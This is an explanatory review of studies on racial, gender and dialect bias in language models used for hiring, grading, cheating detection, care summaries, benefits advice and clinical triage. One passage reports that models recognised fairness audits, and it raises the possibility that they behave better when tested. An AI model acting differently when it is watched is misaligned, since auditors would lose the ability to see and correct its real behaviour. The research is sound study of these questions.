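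These ratios are high largely because most of the models in the audit advanced between 40% and 80% of applicants. An employer that interviewed 9% of White applicants and 7% of Black applicants would also have a gap of two points, but its ratio would be 78%. Employers with hundreds of candidates for a post advance very few, and the audit does not show whether the gaps would shrink in proportion if the models were that selective.

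### Five newer models

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested a proposed explanation for the conflicting results of earlier audits. Martin Lukk had found that models allocating charitable aid favoured minority applicants when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, using Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. They put 40 different names on each of 12 profiles per field and asked the models for a score from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, or a ranking of four applicants. Including follow-up tests, they made 40,726 requests.

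The study made 36 planned comparisons of Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and of women with men, across three fields and three formats. At the usual 5% threshold, 36 tests would produce about two false positives by chance, so the study corrected for the number of tests. None of the 36 differences remained statistically significant. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to +0.2.

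To check whether their test could have missed a real bias when it produced a null result, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial biases in their ranking data. They recovered the large ones almost exactly but could not reliably detect the smallest, which were about the size of the effects in dispute. They then added 12,000 applicant slots to the hiring rankings, which was enough to rule out an average penalty for Black applicants of more than about a twentieth of a place in a ranking of four. The rankings for lending and triage remained too imprecise for such a conclusion.

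The hiring ratings favoured Black applicants by 0.047 of a point on the five-point scale, a slight difference that was not statistically significant after correction. The two audits' results are therefore closer than their headline findings suggest. In recent models, a name has a small effect on a simple hiring decision, and where there is an effect, it usually favours Black applicants. However, the newer audit used only 12 hiring profiles, while the older one covered more than 6,000 vacancies. If most of those 12 profiles were clearly strong or weak, a name would have had few chances to change the decision.

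The order in which applicants were listed affected their rankings about as much as any demographic signal. Applicants listed first ranked 0.11 of a position higher on average, or about one place higher in every nine lists. In standardised units this effect is 0.094, against 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the rankings, but the estimates are too uncertain to tell which is larger. An employer can remove this bias cheaply by shuffling the list and averaging several runs.

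Vohra and Ravikiran also checked whether the models could tell they were being audited. They showed each model its earlier request in a new session and asked what the request was for. When the request contained one application under four names suggesting different races, the models always chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of options, and offered that explanation unprompted 89% of the time. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which could make an audit worthless.

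However, the evidence for such behaviour is incomplete. The models ranked the four applicants equal in all these transparent tests, but they did the same when four otherwise identical applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. A tie is the right answer in such cases whether or not the model recognises a test. The multiple-choice question was also leading, since the models chose "fairness test" for 74% of the disguised lists that contained no racial contrast. When they answered in their own words, they described only 2% of the disguised audits and none of the single applications as fairness tests. Gao and colleagues presented single applications, so recognition is a less likely explanation for their results.

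### Why earlier audits disagreed

Audits published before 2026 reached conflicting conclusions. Vohra and Ravikiran list studies that found favouritism towards women and minorities, studies that found penalties for minority applicants, and one, by Nghiem and colleagues, that found both. In that study, groups that did well when the model compared candidates did badly when it set salaries for one candidate at a time. The studies differ in their models, résumés, group signals and outputs all at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference caused the conflicting results.

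Some of the disagreement comes from counting different kinds of system as "AI". In a widely cited audit, Wilson and Caliskan found that White-associated names won 85% of comparisons. They tested embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that a search tool can find similar texts. These models do not write or reason. The result may well matter for résumé search, but it does not contradict a finding about chatbots.

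Lukk proposed that rating and ranking produce opposite biases, but Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this in hiring. Their test allowed ties, while many earlier audits forced a strict order, so forcing a choice between equally qualified applicants might still produce some of the effect.

A badly designed audit can also show a bias that does not exist. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 of a point lower than White applicants. This was because their schedule had happened to put Black names on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for those with White names. Once both groups had the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01. An early audit found no bias, but Gao and colleagues similarly criticize it for using real résumés that differed in education and experience as well as in name.

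### Dialect

All these audits signal race through names, the signal that developers are most likely to have checked. Applicants also reveal their background through how they write. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) found that older models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, in which "he be working late" means that he usually works late.

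Newer models show the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. One experiment changed the name in a short biography, and the other presented the same message in standard American English and in African American English. In both, the model answered yes-or-no questions about the person or the text, such as whether the person was hireable.

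Names and dialect had opposite effects on hireability. All 19 models called people with Black names hireable more often than people with White names, by 3.1 points on average, but called writers of African American English hireable less often, by 30.5 points. The models also judged these writers' texts professional in tone less often, by 77 points. An auditor who tested only names would have concluded that the models slightly favour Black applicants.

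Even the names had less flattering effects on the answers to other questions. The models described people with Black names as self-disciplined 6 points less often, and people with Asian names as more intelligent but less confident. Törnberg suspects that developers corrected the one judgement that outsiders regularly check and left related stereotypes in place. This explanation fits the pattern well, but nobody has confirmed it by examining the training process.

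The size of the dialect penalty is uncertain. The estimate comes from 15 short self-introductions, which the researcher wrote by systematically applying a list of dialect features, and real applicants may use fewer of them in a job application. "Professional tone" also partly means following the conventions of standard written English, so a model's "no" may reflect how recruiters would see the text. A lower hireability judgement for identical content is much harder to defend. The penalty matters most where applicants write freely, as in cover letters or chat interviews, and least for a CV that lists only dates and job titles.

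The format of the question matters more for dialect than it did for names. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models rated tweets in African American English lower than tweets in standard English. The gap was larger when models compared the tweets directly than when they rated each one separately, and it grew further when the prompt named the dialect. An employer who asks a model to choose between two cover letters may therefore get a more biased answer than one who asks for separate scores.

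### More realistic vacancies, and a way to remove the bias

Most audits give the model a bare instruction. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) added details a real employer might include: the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. All the prompts also told the model not to discriminate. These warnings kept gaps in interview rates close to zero when the instruction was bare. With the added details, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black over White candidates and of women over men. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer ones have since replaced.

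Praise for diversity on Meta's careers page does not seem to explain the gaps, which stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted those phrases. Asking the model to reason before it answered removed the gap in one setting, but adding the top-10% rule brought it back. The written reasoning did not reveal the cause. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the signal of the applicant's group changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

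Removing names did not stop models from treating applicants unequally. When Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The colleges may also differ in prestige, so this result alone does not prove that the models were responding to race.

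Stronger evidence comes from an attempt to edit race and gender out of the models' internal processing. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, and took the difference between the two averages as a "race direction", u. The amount of an activation v that lies along this direction is the product ⟨v, u⟩. They then moved every activation to the midpoint b between the two groups:

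v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Suppose the average is 5 for one group and 1 for the other, so b is 3. An activation measuring 4.6 along the race direction moves down by 1.6, and one measuring 1.2 moves up by 1.8. Both end at 3, and the rest of each activation is unchanged. The researchers made this change for race and gender at every layer of the model and every word.

The edit usually cut the gaps to under 1 point, and always to under 2.5. It also reduced the college gap, even though the directions came from texts that signalled race in other ways. This supports the view that the models had inferred race from the college. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The edit looks like a better remedy than a warning in the prompt, but it requires access to a model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model would depend on the developer to apply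 it. The method also covers only the groups for which somebody has computed a direction, in this case Black and White, male and female.

Nobody has yet tested the newest models with these realistic prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran's null results come from minimal prompts that name no company, so they do not show whether such gaps persist.

### Pay and the wording of the advertisement

Keita and colleagues studied how language models treat the same candidate in tasks beyond choosing whom to interview. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. They then had five models, most of them old, estimate a salary, suggest jobs and write a short recommendation for each version. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral. Each model did the tasks in two roles, first as an ordinary recruiter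 and then as a senior expert with fairness training.

The average salary estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male version in all ten combinations of model and role. The fairness-trained role did not reliably narrow the difference. Job suggestions differed less, though managerial titles came first 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for men.

But Keita and colleagues had also varied the wording between the male and female versions, using terms that people tend to apply to each gender, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. To separate the effect of wording from that of names, they combined male and female names with both kinds of wording on 300 of the résumés. Male-coded wording raised the estimate in every model tested. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of four models in the recruiter role and in one of four in the expert role. Where the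 name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap.

These results do not contradict the interview audits, because a model can favour women at one step and men at another. Gerszberg and colleagues found this in older models, which rated women as more qualified and more hireable but mostly offered them less money. GPT-4o-mini is a less clear example. It advanced women more often in the audit by Gao and colleagues and, in the role of a recruiter, estimated salaries about $900 lower for them in the study by Keita and colleagues. In the crossed test, however, the salary gap followed the CV's wording, with no detectable effect of the name, so a woman whose CV described her as a technical lead might not have received a lower estimate.

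The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how models score applicants. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work for the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, had six small open models rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate. Women scored 7.53 on average for advertisements full of words like "collaborative" and 6.72 for those full of words like "competitive". The difference for men was smaller and not statistically significant.

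Kitahara and Yamaguchi also compared advertisements that stressed equal opportunity with ones that asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style. Average scores were lower with the second kind, falling from 8.45 to 6.25 for Black candidates and from 7.16 to 6.16 for White candidates. They call this a penalty for non-White candidates, whose scores did fall further. But White candidates had the lowest average under both kinds of advertisement, so the exclusive wording nearly removed the other groups' lead. The profiles stated each candidate's race outright, which few real applications do, and the models were far smaller than the leading ones.

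### The Workday case

The best-known legal dispute over automated hiring in the United States concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging discrimination because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). Mobley says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

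On June 22, 2026, the federal judge Rita Lin allowed most of the recently amended claims to go ahead. A Reuters report, carried as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), gives the main points of the ruling:

- California's anti-discrimination law can apply to Workday even when the applicant and the job are elsewhere, because the alleged conduct took place at its Californian headquarters.
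- The plaintiffs may pursue the claim that the software screens out people by signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment, in breach of the federal Americans with Disabilities Act.
- The claim on behalf of Asian American applicants fails, because the plaintiffs did not follow the proper procedure for adding it.

Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that at an earlier hearing Lin called Workday's position on California law "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of every state and country instead.

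The ruling decided which claims may proceed, and no court has found that Workday discriminated against anyone. The suit, still a proposed class action, alleges discrimination against Black applicants, women and people over 40. Workday calls the claims false. It told Reuters that its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else".

The Reuters report does not identify Workday's software as generative. Screening tools of this kind may only score or filter applications, like the predictive systems that banks use for loans. The audits of chatbots are therefore not evidence for or against Workday, but a ruling on who is liable for a screening tool would probably matter to companies that sell generative ones.

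A paired audit of names also cannot detect the unequal effects of penalizing employment gaps. If a tool marks down every applicant who has been out of work for a year, it treats Emily and Lakisha alike but rejects more people who have been seriously ill. Detecting this requires comparing the selection rates of disabled and non-disabled applicants, and judging whether it is justified requires deciding whether the job needs an unbroken work history. Employers and vendors hold most of the records, and many applicants do not know that software screened them.

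## Education: grading, feedback and suspicion of cheating

A model may process a student's work every week to mark it, comment on it or check who wrote it, whereas a job applicant usually encounters a given employer's software only once. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2025) cites a survey in which one in four American teachers had already used generative AI to assess student work. Nearly all the evidence of bias comes from experiments with invented students or old essays, so it mostly concerns how models could affect students' records rather than how they have. The main exception is the evidence on suspicion of cheating.

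### Marks

For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 60 good answers, 20 each in maths, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammatical errors, once in casual language and once in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They had two older open models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, mark all the versions out of 10, with instructions to ignore grammar, style and non-standard English.

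Style made little difference in maths and programming. In essays, both models took off marks for it anyway:

| Change to the essay | Average deduction, Llama | Average deduction, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Casual language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Llama's deductions for casual language had a standard deviation of only about 0.45, so nearly every casual essay lost around two marks. However, the sample was only 20 essays, all written by the researchers. Rewriting an argument in slang can also make it less clear, so some of the penalty may be for content that the rewriting damaged. No teachers marked the rewritten versions, so it is unclear whether people would have been more lenient.

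Telling a model who the student is can also change the mark it gives. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5, an older model, gave identical writing different scores depending on the pupil's stated race, social class and type of school. A model may also guess a student's background without being told. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports larger scoring errors for non-native writers when the model correctly identified them as non-native, although the pattern differed between essay topics. The paper found no overall effect of gender.

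Human markers are more accurate than AI models, at least on questions about meaning. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) combined 890 results, mostly from older models, across eight studies of schoolchildren's short answers. One question asked for a character trait of a girl in a story. Human markers agreed with each other almost perfectly (0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while GPT-4 scored 0.50. Models often accepted a passing emotion, such as "frustrated", as a trait.

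People are not clearly fairer than AI tools. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) mentions a study in which AI tools reproduced a racial bias already present in essay grading, giving Black students lower scores than Asian students.

A second marker can correct a mark that was influenced by the student's identity, provided they see neither the student's name nor the first mark. Hiding the name doesn't prevent a penalty for writing style, because the style is still visible in the essay. Correcting that penalty probably requires a human second marker using a rubric that scores argument and expression separately.

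### Written feedback

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four older models, including GPT-4o, to comment as an English teacher would on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. They kept the essays the same and varied only an added sentence about the student, which said, for example, that the student was Black, had a learning disability or was unmotivated. For each description, they then identified the 20 words that most distinguished the resulting feedback.

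Feedback to students described as English learners contained more words like "spelling", "verb" and "tense", and fewer like "evidence", "reasoning" and "counterargument". Feedback to Black students contained more praise and less criticism. In response to an essay about compulsory community service, GPT-3.5 suggested discussing how service could empower "young Black leaders". The model more often told girls that it "loved" something.

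The 20 words most typical of feedback to English learners made up 4.9% of the feedback when the prompt did not describe the student, and 8.7% when it called the student an English learner. The equivalent share for Black students rose from 1.0% to 2.9%. Some of each increase was inevitable because Tan and colleagues chose the words for being common in feedback to that group, so the words themselves are more informative than the percentages.

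Teachers want some adaptation, and the prompt asked for feedback suited to the student's needs. A student learning English may well need help with verbs, but comments on the argument also became rarer, which is a problem. Race doesn't justify different feedback in the same way, since the essay had the same weaknesses whoever wrote it.

Teachers show similar biases. According to research that Tan and colleagues review, teachers, especially White ones, tend to overpraise minority students and hold back criticism for fear of seeming racist. But no teachers commented on these 600 essays, so we can't tell whether their bias is larger or smaller than the AI's.

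Gender had a less consistent effect in the study by Du and colleagues, which used somewhat newer models. They told six models that an essay was by John at an all-boys school or Emily at an all-girls school. The feedback differed detectably for GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro or two DeepSeek models. The difference was small for GPT-5 mini and very large for Llama. Changing male words in the essay itself to female ones shifted the feedback of all six models, while the reverse change had no clear effect. These tests measure how much two sets of comments differ, but not which set is worse. From reading samples, Du and colleagues concluded that the models gave more suggestions in response to male cues and more commands in response to female cues.

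Neither experiment measured whether students learned less. Feedback rarely enters a student's record, and few schools have a procedure for appealing a comment, so preventing biased feedback matters more than correcting it afterwards. In the study by Tan and colleagues, names alone had weaker and less consistent effects than explicit descriptions. Teachers can therefore avoid much of the problem by leaving race and gender out of the prompt, and by asking for comments on the argument whenever they mention a student's learning need.

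### How detectors of AI-written text work

A detector is a classifier that takes in a text and outputs a label or a score. Although detectors are not generative models, schools want them only because generative models can write essays, so false accusations from detector results are an indirect harm of generative AI.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) divides detectors into three families. The oldest detectors use a language model's probabilities to measure how predictable each word is. Zero-shot detectors use these probabilities in more elaborate ways, such as comparing those that two models assign to the same text. Trained classifiers learn from large collections of human and AI-written text.

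A common measure of predictability is perplexity. If a language model gives the words of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, each based on the words before it, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A text's perplexity is higher when its words are less probable. It is 10 if every word had a probability of 1/10, and 50 if every word had a probability of 1/50. AI-written text tends to have low perplexity because models favour probable words. Honest writing that relies on common words and stock phrases also tends to score low, so a detector can flag fluent but simple prose.

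In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI detectors on essays by American eighth-graders and on essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. The detectors misclassified more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on the American ones, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). One detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). False flags fell sharply when the researchers had ChatGPT make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays sound more native, and rose when they had it simplify the vocabulary of the American essays. This is good evidence that word choice caused much of the gap.

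### Error rates now

The leading commercial detectors seem to have largely fixed this problem. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. It flagged almost none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect. They found no sign of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test.

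In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) got a similar result: neither GPTZero nor its competitor Pangram flagged any of 306 academic abstracts from 2013 to 2015. But with a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, and even a 0.5% rate would mean 100 false flags at a university that checks 20,000 honest essays. Text length may also matter. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that Turnitin, which sells a detector, reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words.

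Publicly available detectors are far less dependable. Park and colleagues tested 13 of them at default settings on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT's release. One detector flagged almost none of the manuscripts as AI-generated, and another flagged all of them. Revision by native-speaking editors raised one detector's false-positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%, so polishing one's English does not reliably protect against being falsely flagged. The study had no comparison group of native writers, so it cannot show whether detectors falsely flag non-native writers more often.

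Even a detector with a low false-positive rate can lead to accusations against students who used AI only in ways their university allows. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of existing abstracts. The detector Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the results and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%, depending on the period. These flags were correct in that AI had changed the wording, but they don't show whether a student was allowed to use it. When the researchers put AI-rewritten texts through a "humanizer", software that disguises AI writing, the detectors caught fewer than 4% of them. A student who disguises AI writing in order to cheat may therefore be less likely to be flagged than one who openly uses AI to tidy up a draft.

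### What suspicion costs real students

Isley and colleagues used admissions data that include real decisions, not just laboratory judgements. The programme banned AI, yet in 2025 GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point lower chance of admission, after adjustment for hundreds of other details of the application. For a typical applicant who used AI, the total difference was about 3.5 percentage points. Factors not recorded in the application files could explain part of this difference.

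The admissions office did not use a detector, so any penalty came from readers' own impressions. A test of staff's ability to tell AI essays from human ones found that, shown one of each, they would pick out the AI essay about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the essays staff suspected were AI-written, the detector GPTZero classified roughly a third as human. Staff also gave suspected essays lower ratings, even after adjustment for measured quality and for whether GPTZero had flagged the essay. Some honest applicants probably lost marks this way. A rejected applicant has little chance of finding out, let alone appealing, but the programme overhauled its admissions process after seeing the results.

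There is less evidence about school pupils. In a survey of American teenagers by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, reported by Klein (2024), 20% of Black teenagers said someone had wrongly flagged their work as AI-generated, compared with 7% of white and 10% of Latino teenagers. These figures are self-reported, and some of the teenagers whose work was flagged may have used AI. The detector tests above compared writers by language background, not race, so they cannot show whether the software or the teachers caused the difference. For autistic students, *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* cites only anecdotal reports of false accusations.

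An AI-detector flag is harder to appeal than a plagiarism report, because the report identifies a copied source that anyone can check, while the detector gives only a label and a probability. Karr and colleagues want any flag to lead to a review of drafts, revision history, declared AI use and the student's own explanation of the work. This should clear most honest students who kept their drafts. Running the essay through a second detector is a poor substitute because it adds another score but no evidence that a panel can check.

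### Team roles and lecture slides

*Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (Entezami, Lan and Endres, 2026) tested how GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 divided invented classes of 28 students into four teams: core development, interface design, databases and quality assurance. Each model made 11,200 assignments. The students' names suggested their gender and one of seven nationalities.

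When given only names, the models tended to assign men to core development and women to interface design. With GPT-4.1, a man's odds of getting interface design over core development were 0.12 times a woman's. If women were equally likely to get either, men would get interface design about 11% of the time. Nationality mattered too. For example, South Korean names were assigned to interface design more often than Chinese names. This version of the test is artificial, because names alone give a model no proper basis for choosing.

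The more informative version gave each student a set of skills that suited two of the teams. Over 99% of assignments were to a suitable team, but gender still influenced which one. For students suited to both core development and interface design, a man's odds of being assigned to core development were 2.5 times a woman's with GPT-4.1, 2.8 times with GPT-5.2 and 1.4 times with DeepSeek. If women were split evenly between the two roles, 72%, 74% and 59% of men, respectively, would get core development. An instructor looking at one class would see nothing wrong, because nearly every student would have a suitable role.

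No real student got a role this way. Instructors can easily address the problem by replacing names with numbers, asking students what they want to do, or rotating the roles during the course.

Entezami and colleagues also generated 500 pictures from topics in real software engineering lectures. By their counts, GPT Image 2 drew a man in 125 of its 134 pictures of one person, and Google's Imagen 4 did so in 87 of 114. About 74% of American bachelor's students in computer science are men, so Imagen 4's share of 76% roughly matches the student body, while GPT Image 2's 93% exaggerates the imbalance. Most of the people pictured alone also had light skin. Pictures of groups were more varied, and those from GPT Image 2 had nearly equal numbers of men and women. The study did not test whether such slides affect students. A lecturer who notices the pattern can specify who should be in the picture.

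### Plans for behaviour and support

In the United States, a pupil with a disability has an individualized education program (IEP), a document that sets out the support the school will provide. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* includes a 2024 test of Khan Academy's tool for drafting these plans. The prompts described a hypothetical pupil and varied only the race. These are some of the measures in the 69 plans:

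| Measure | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-group or one-to-one maths teaching | 28% | 43% | 81% |
| Tutoring | 4% | 0% | 29% |
| Timers to keep the pupil on task | 48% | 4% | 10% |
| Consistent use of routines | 60% | 30% | 5% |

The plans gave White pupils more teaching and Black pupils more behaviour management. The gaps in maths teaching, timers and routines are too large to be explained by chance, even allowing for the number of measures compared. The prompts were deliberately poor, and a teacher who described a real child in detail might get a better plan. Many drafts also contained obvious mistakes, such as including staff training in a child's plan. An experienced teacher could easily catch these mistakes, but the racial pattern is not easy to notice because each plan looks reasonable by itself.

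Chalkbeat reports that Common Sense Media found a similar pattern in plans for managing behaviour. Testers gave Google's Gemini and MagicSchool, an assistant for teachers, the same description of an aggressive pupil who struggled with reading, 50 times with names typical of white Americans and 50 times with names typical of Black Americans. The plans for Black-sounding names were more punitive overall. Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" for Annie and "immediate" responses for Lakeesha. The published examples are suggestive but do not show how large the average difference was.

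Both companies said they could not reproduce the result, but Google switched off the shortcut for generating such plans while it did more testing. MagicSchool pointed out that it tells teachers not to enter names. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises schools not to use AI for IEPs or behaviour plans, because these require information gathered from many sources over a long time. A parent can challenge a plan that is wrong for the child, but cannot know what the tool would have proposed under another name. The school could find out by running the same prompt many times with different names before it lets teachers use the tool.

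## Public services: case summaries, advice and triage

English councils assess older people's needs to decide how much care to give them. A social worker visits the person and writes notes, and a manager who has never met the person may then decide how much help to offer and how soon. If a language model summarises the notes first, the manager works from the summary. Although the model doesn't make the decision, if it changes "has fallen three times and cannot wash alone" to "manages well despite poor mobility", the manager may reasonably offer fewer hours of care.

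### The same care notes for a man and a woman

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for this at the London School of Economics, using real records in which social workers at a London council described older people's needs between 2010 and 2020. Rickman made a gender-swapped copy of each of 617 records, leaving out cases such as domestic violence or mastectomy, where a swap would change more than the gender.

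Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, which produced 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 male-female pairs. Two of the models, Google's T5 and Meta's BART, dated from 2019, and the other two, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, from 2024. Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in tone, topics or individual words. T5 and BART showed some. Gemma showed the most:

| Term in Gemma's summaries | Female versions | Male versions |
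|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

The word "text" is so common because Gemma often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the man. In one pair, Gemma described an 84-year-old man living alone as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", and a woman with the same record as "independent and able to maintain her personal care". In another, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid, while the woman's called them "subsequent health complications".

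These differences arose mainly because the models left information out. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found that a model had made up a condition only 18 times.

The quoted pairs are among the starkest. Overall, Gemma's summaries of men contained about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms, so many pairs must have been fairly similar. Chance also affects any single pair, because the models' settings vary the wording on each run. But one sentence can matter a lot to the person it describes. BART's summary of one woman ended by saying she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", which the man's summary lacked. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, too few for the difference to be statistically significant.

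Rickman did not measure the care anyone received or show the summaries to care managers to see what they would decide. Milder wording could plausibly lead to less care, but this remains an inference. Rickman expects that meeting the person would correct some false impressions, but not all.

Later accounts have sometimes misreported the result. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes Gemma as recasting women's physical problems as anxiety and emotional sensitivity, but Rickman found that Gemma used more mental health terms for men. The commentary's claim that choosing a model is a clinical decision is better supported, because a council that picked Llama 3 would have avoided the measured differences. Both models are now old, and Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care* reports Google's response that Gemma had reached its third generation. The 2025 findings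 therefore don't show how current models would summarise the same notes.

### Advice that depends on who asks, and in which language

People who ask a chatbot about benefits rarely state their gender or ethnicity, but their writing can reveal it. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, appended the same questions to each of 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. One set of questions gave all the details relevant to a US benefit and asked whether the user was eligible. Llama 3 and Qwen3, both older models, were less likely to answer yes for women and non-binary people than for men.

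The average difference seems small. In the paper's plots, the gender effects for benefits appear to be around 0.05 log-odds at most, enough to lower a 50% chance of a "yes" to about 49%. On legal rights, though, Llama 3 gave more favourable answers to women than to men. The earlier conversations differed in content as well as style, and some users may have stated their identity outright, so the results do not isolate the effect of how people write.

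The language of a question can affect which country's rules a chatbot applies. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts on subjects such as unemployment insurance, in English and in Mandarin, without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models applied American rules in 74.5% of their replies to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3% of their replies to Mandarin prompts. A Chinese speaker in Ohio could therefore get a fluent explanation of a scheme that she cannot join. Without that instruction, replies to English prompts were often general or compared several countries. Naming the country would probably prevent most of these errors, but a recent immigrant may not realise that this is necessary.

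When a question names the law, the language it is asked in may affect accuracy much less than which country's law it concerns. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested three models on the data protection laws of the European Union and Saudi Arabia. Their accuracy was 89% to 93% on the European law and 29% to 46% on the Saudi one. Asking in Arabic instead of English lowered accuracy for two models and raised it for the third, but none of these differences was clearly larger than chance. Translating a chatbot's interface would not help a Saudi user much if the model gets most questions about Saudi law wrong.

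An official chatbot can reduce both problems by looking up its answers in its own government's documents. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) describes how Portugal's chatbot, which opened to the public in January 2025, does this with the pages of a portal covering more than 2,300 public services. This should keep foreign rules out of the answers, but it would not necessarily stop the model from answering men and women differently.

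### Triage and treatment

Many American emergency departments rate each patient's urgency from 1, for someone who needs immediate life-saving treatment, to 5, for someone who probably needs no tests or procedures. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, had ten open models rate children's cases, including 352 real visits. They then added one line about the child's background, for example that the family was uninsured or needed an interpreter, and compared the ratings:

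shift = rating with the added line − rating without it

A positive shift means the model rates the child's case as less urgent. The prompt included an instruction to ignore background of this kind, yet Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B changed its rating in 16.02% of comparisons. Further training on triage cases cut this to 5.27%. Larger models and models built for medicine were not reliably more consistent.

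These percentages combine shifts in both directions, so they don't measure gaps between groups. Some of the added lines, such as arrival by ambulance or a recent hospital stay for a related complaint, might reasonably affect a nurse's judgement. The comparison was also with a version that had no added line, so some models may have reacted to the extra text itself rather than to the information about the child.

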